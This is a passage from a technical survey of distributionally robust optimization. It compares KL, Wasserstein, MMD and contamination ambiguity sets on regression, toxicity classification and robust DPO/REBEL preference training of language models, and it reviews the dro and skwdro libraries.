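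With spikes in the test data, the contamination set gave the best trade-off between the mean and variance of the cost. Without spikes, its best result was similar to the best baselines' results, and a large $\epsilon$ made its decisions too cautious. For one of the Bayesian KL methods, increasing the radius eventually had no effect. This happens once a KL ball contains the distribution that puts all its weight on the worst sampled scenario.

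This test favored the set because the spikes are exactly the kind of contamination the set describes. It put the Wasserstein baseline at a disadvantage because outlier-robust methods discount a fraction of the training data as unreliable, whereas here the unusual demand was real and appeared only after training.

The contamination set took 1.3 seconds in total, compared with 1.7 to 3.6 for the KL methods and 23.5 for the Wasserstein method. It was faster than the Bayesian KL methods partly because it used half as many sampled scenarios, which Chen and colleagues say was enough for stable results.

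#### House prices in California

The second experiment comes closer to the protocol above. Chen and colleagues trained linear models on the eastern half of a California housing dataset and tested them on the western fifth. They dropped the records in between so that nearby houses would not appear in both the training and test data. They chose all tuning parameters by cross-validation over geographic blocks within the eastern half. The table gives the errors in units of $10,000.

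| Method | Mean absolute error | Average of the worst 2 percent of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination set | 10.7 | 23.9 |
| Wasserstein ball | 12.3 | 26.5 |
| ERM, absolute error | 12.7 | 27.7 |
| Conditional value at risk | 13.0 | 27.2 |
| Ridge regression | 13.2 | 27.7 |

The Wasserstein ball reduced the average error by 3 percent compared with ERM, and the contamination set reduced it by 16 percent. But the contamination set also had a different nominal distribution, a smooth statistical model that Chen and colleagues fitted to the eastern data, so some of the gain may come from the model rather than the set. Testing a Wasserstein ball centered on the same model would have separated the two effects.

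ERM's error was identical in all 100 repetitions because each used the same records and the same split. The repetitions therefore measure the randomness in the algorithms, not how the ranking would change under another shift. However, Chen and colleagues report that their set kept a favorable trade-off when they varied the width of the gap between east and west.

#### Online comments

The third experiment used CivilComments, a benchmark in which a classifier labels online comments as toxic or not. The test measures accuracy on 16 groups, defined by the identity a comment mentions and its true label. All methods trained a linear classifier on the same fixed word features.

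| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Conditional value at risk | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Chi-square ball | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| GroupDRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| GroupDRO with contamination | 82.8% | 51.6% |

GroupDRO lets the adversary choose any mixture of the groups but not reweight comments within a group. It uses the group labels, and its worst-group accuracy was nearly double that of the chi-square ball, which identifies hard cases from the losses alone. The experiment did not include KL, but a KL ball around the data also reweights individual comments by their loss, so I expect it to have the same disadvantage.

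Adding the contamination term raised both accuracies further, though 51.6 percent is still close to guessing on a two-way choice. GroupDRO trained only on the comments inside the bulk region did no better than plain GroupDRO, so the gain did not come from removing unusual comments.

### Language models and changing preferences

In preference training, people or a scoring model compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts a language model to favor the preferred answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes this adjustment with a logistic loss that falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises relative to the same ratio in a reference copy of the model.

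The people who supply preference comparisons may want different things from the people who later use the model. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* introduces Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO to handle this mismatch. Both solve the robust problem approximately. The KL version fixes the penalty coefficient on the divergence instead of the radius, as described earlier, and the Wasserstein version adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

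In practice the Wasserstein version also fixes a penalty on distance, which then determines the radius. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) explains that both projects penalize the squared length of the gradient, $\rho\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2$, because the theoretically correct penalty is unstable on small batches. To first order, an adversary penalized by $\lambda$ per unit of squared distance raises the loss by $\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2/(4\lambda)$, so $\rho=0.005$ corresponds to $\lambda=50$. Neither the KL nor the Wasserstein method controls the size of its ball, so the experiments cannot compare balls of known size.

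#### Tests of robust DPO

One experiment trained GPT-2, a small model, on preferences generated by a score that weighted fear at 90 percent and anger at 10 percent, then shifted the weight toward anger for testing. Ordinary DPO did best near the original mixture but got worse as the weights moved, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable. A second experiment trained Llama models with 1 billion parameters on one pair of quality scores at a time and tested them on five scores, including three not used in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five.

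A third experiment measured performance on six standard benchmarks, and the table shows three of them. Where the paper lists several settings, the table uses the one with the best instruction-following score.

| Model size | Method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | DPO, stopped early | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| | Wasserstein DPO | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
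| | KL DPO | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| | Wasserstein DPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| | KL DPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| | KL DPO | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KL DPO was clearly ahead on instruction following at every model size, and on mathematics for the two larger models. It was behind on multistep reasoning, by a wide margin for the largest model. Scores on the other three benchmarks changed little in most cases. The largest model has no Wasserstein result because training on a gradient penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of compute.

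These models had already been trained to follow instructions, and the table does not give their scores before DPO. A mathematics score of 0.03 for an 8-billion-parameter model suggests that ordinary DPO may have damaged an existing ability. If so, KL DPO may have scored higher because it changed the model less. A smaller learning rate or a stronger penalty for departing from the reference model might have done the same. The comparison for the smallest model did include early stopping, and KL DPO kept its lead on instruction following.

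#### Tests of robust REBEL

Sahu and Wells apply the same ideas to REBEL, an algorithm that replaces the logistic loss with a regression. The current model generates two answers to each prompt, a second model scores both, and training fits the change in their relative log-probability to the difference in score. Sahu and Wells built Wasserstein, KL and chi-square versions and compared them with the DPO versions.

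The main numerical test uses Llama models trained on one collection of prompts and tested on HH-RLHF, a separate collection of human preferences. A model wins on a pair of answers if training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of wins.

| Method | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
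| Wasserstein DPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| KL DPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| KL REBEL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| Chi-square REBEL | 77.3 | 78.0 |

KL beat Wasserstein in all four comparisons, but by only 0.3 to 1.2 points. The stated error margins are 1.1 to 1.6 points, and the test's sample size of at most 1,024 pairs alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.4 points. Since all the methods were tested on the same pairs, comparing two methods only on the pairs where they disagree could be more precise. Moving from DPO to REBEL added about 2 points, as much as adding robustness did, so the training algorithm mattered more than the choice between KL and Wasserstein distance.

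Chi-square REBEL was also the most stable in the test with fear and anger. This is a reason to test a chi-square ball alongside KL, since the two behave almost identically at small radii but differ in how sharply they weight the highest losses.

The shift in these experiments may lie outside both balls. When users' preferences change, the same two answers can receive the opposite label. A KL ball can only reweight comparisons already in the data, and the Wasserstein penalty that Sahu and Wells describe moves the numerical representation of the text while keeping the label. The gains may therefore reflect regularization as much as protection against the intended shift. Using a transport cost that permits label changes, like the one described earlier for inconsistent fault labels, would test that protection more directly.

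### The missing comparison with MMD

None of these studies, nor the comparison on electricity data in the previous section, includes an MMD ball in its main results. Most of the MMD experiments described earlier used ERM or a ridge penalty as the baseline. The experiment on perturbed digits comes closest to a direct comparison because it tests Kernel DRO against adversarial training, which corresponds to a Wasserstein ball of order infinity. Kernel DRO did better on clean images and worse on large perturbations. One experiment on one kind of shift, with an approximate method on each side, is far too little evidence to rank MMD against KL divergence and Wasserstein distance.

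Software is no longer much of an obstacle for small models. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents dro, an open-source Python library that combines 14 robust formulations and nine types of model into 79 methods. The library includes all three distances, as well as chi-square, total variation, Sinkhorn and other combined sets.

| Distance | Linear and kernel models | Tree ensembles and neural networks |
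|---|---|---|
| KL | convex solver | approximate methods |
| Wasserstein | convex solver | approximate methods |
| MMD | convex solver | not supported |

The library follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning package, so a user can switch distances without rewriting the rest of a test. For Wasserstein distance, the user can choose whether the adversary may change the features, the labels or both. The library can generate the worst-case distribution for some methods, so the user can check it for impossible data before trusting a result.

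Liu, Wang and colleagues report that grouping constraints and using approximations gave speed-ups of 10 to more than 1,000 times over baseline implementations. The table lists average running times in seconds with and without these changes.

| Method | 1,000 records: before | After | 10,000 records: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.84 | 0.18 | 32.2 | 2.25 |
| MMD | 261 | 0.76 | over 7,200 | 31.2 |
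| Outlier-robust Wasserstein | 114 | 11.8 | 9,977 | 141 |

At these speeds, five-fold cross-validation over ten radii with 10,000 records would take about two minutes for KL and 26 minutes for MMD. Trying five bandwidths as well would bring MMD to a little over two hours. The Wasserstein row is for a more complicated variant, so it does not show how long a plain Wasserstein ball would take. The timings do not measure accuracy.

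For neural networks, a user can also use skwdro (Florian, Azizian and colleagues, 2026), which is designed only for Wasserstein distance. It wraps an existing PyTorch model and makes its loss robust with few changes to the code. It also provides ready-made scikit-learn estimators for some common problems. To handle many kinds of model, it smooths the robust objective with an entropy term, much as Sinkhorn DRO does. Comparing KL in dro with Wasserstein distance in skwdro would therefore mix the effect of the ambiguity measure with the effect of the smoothing.
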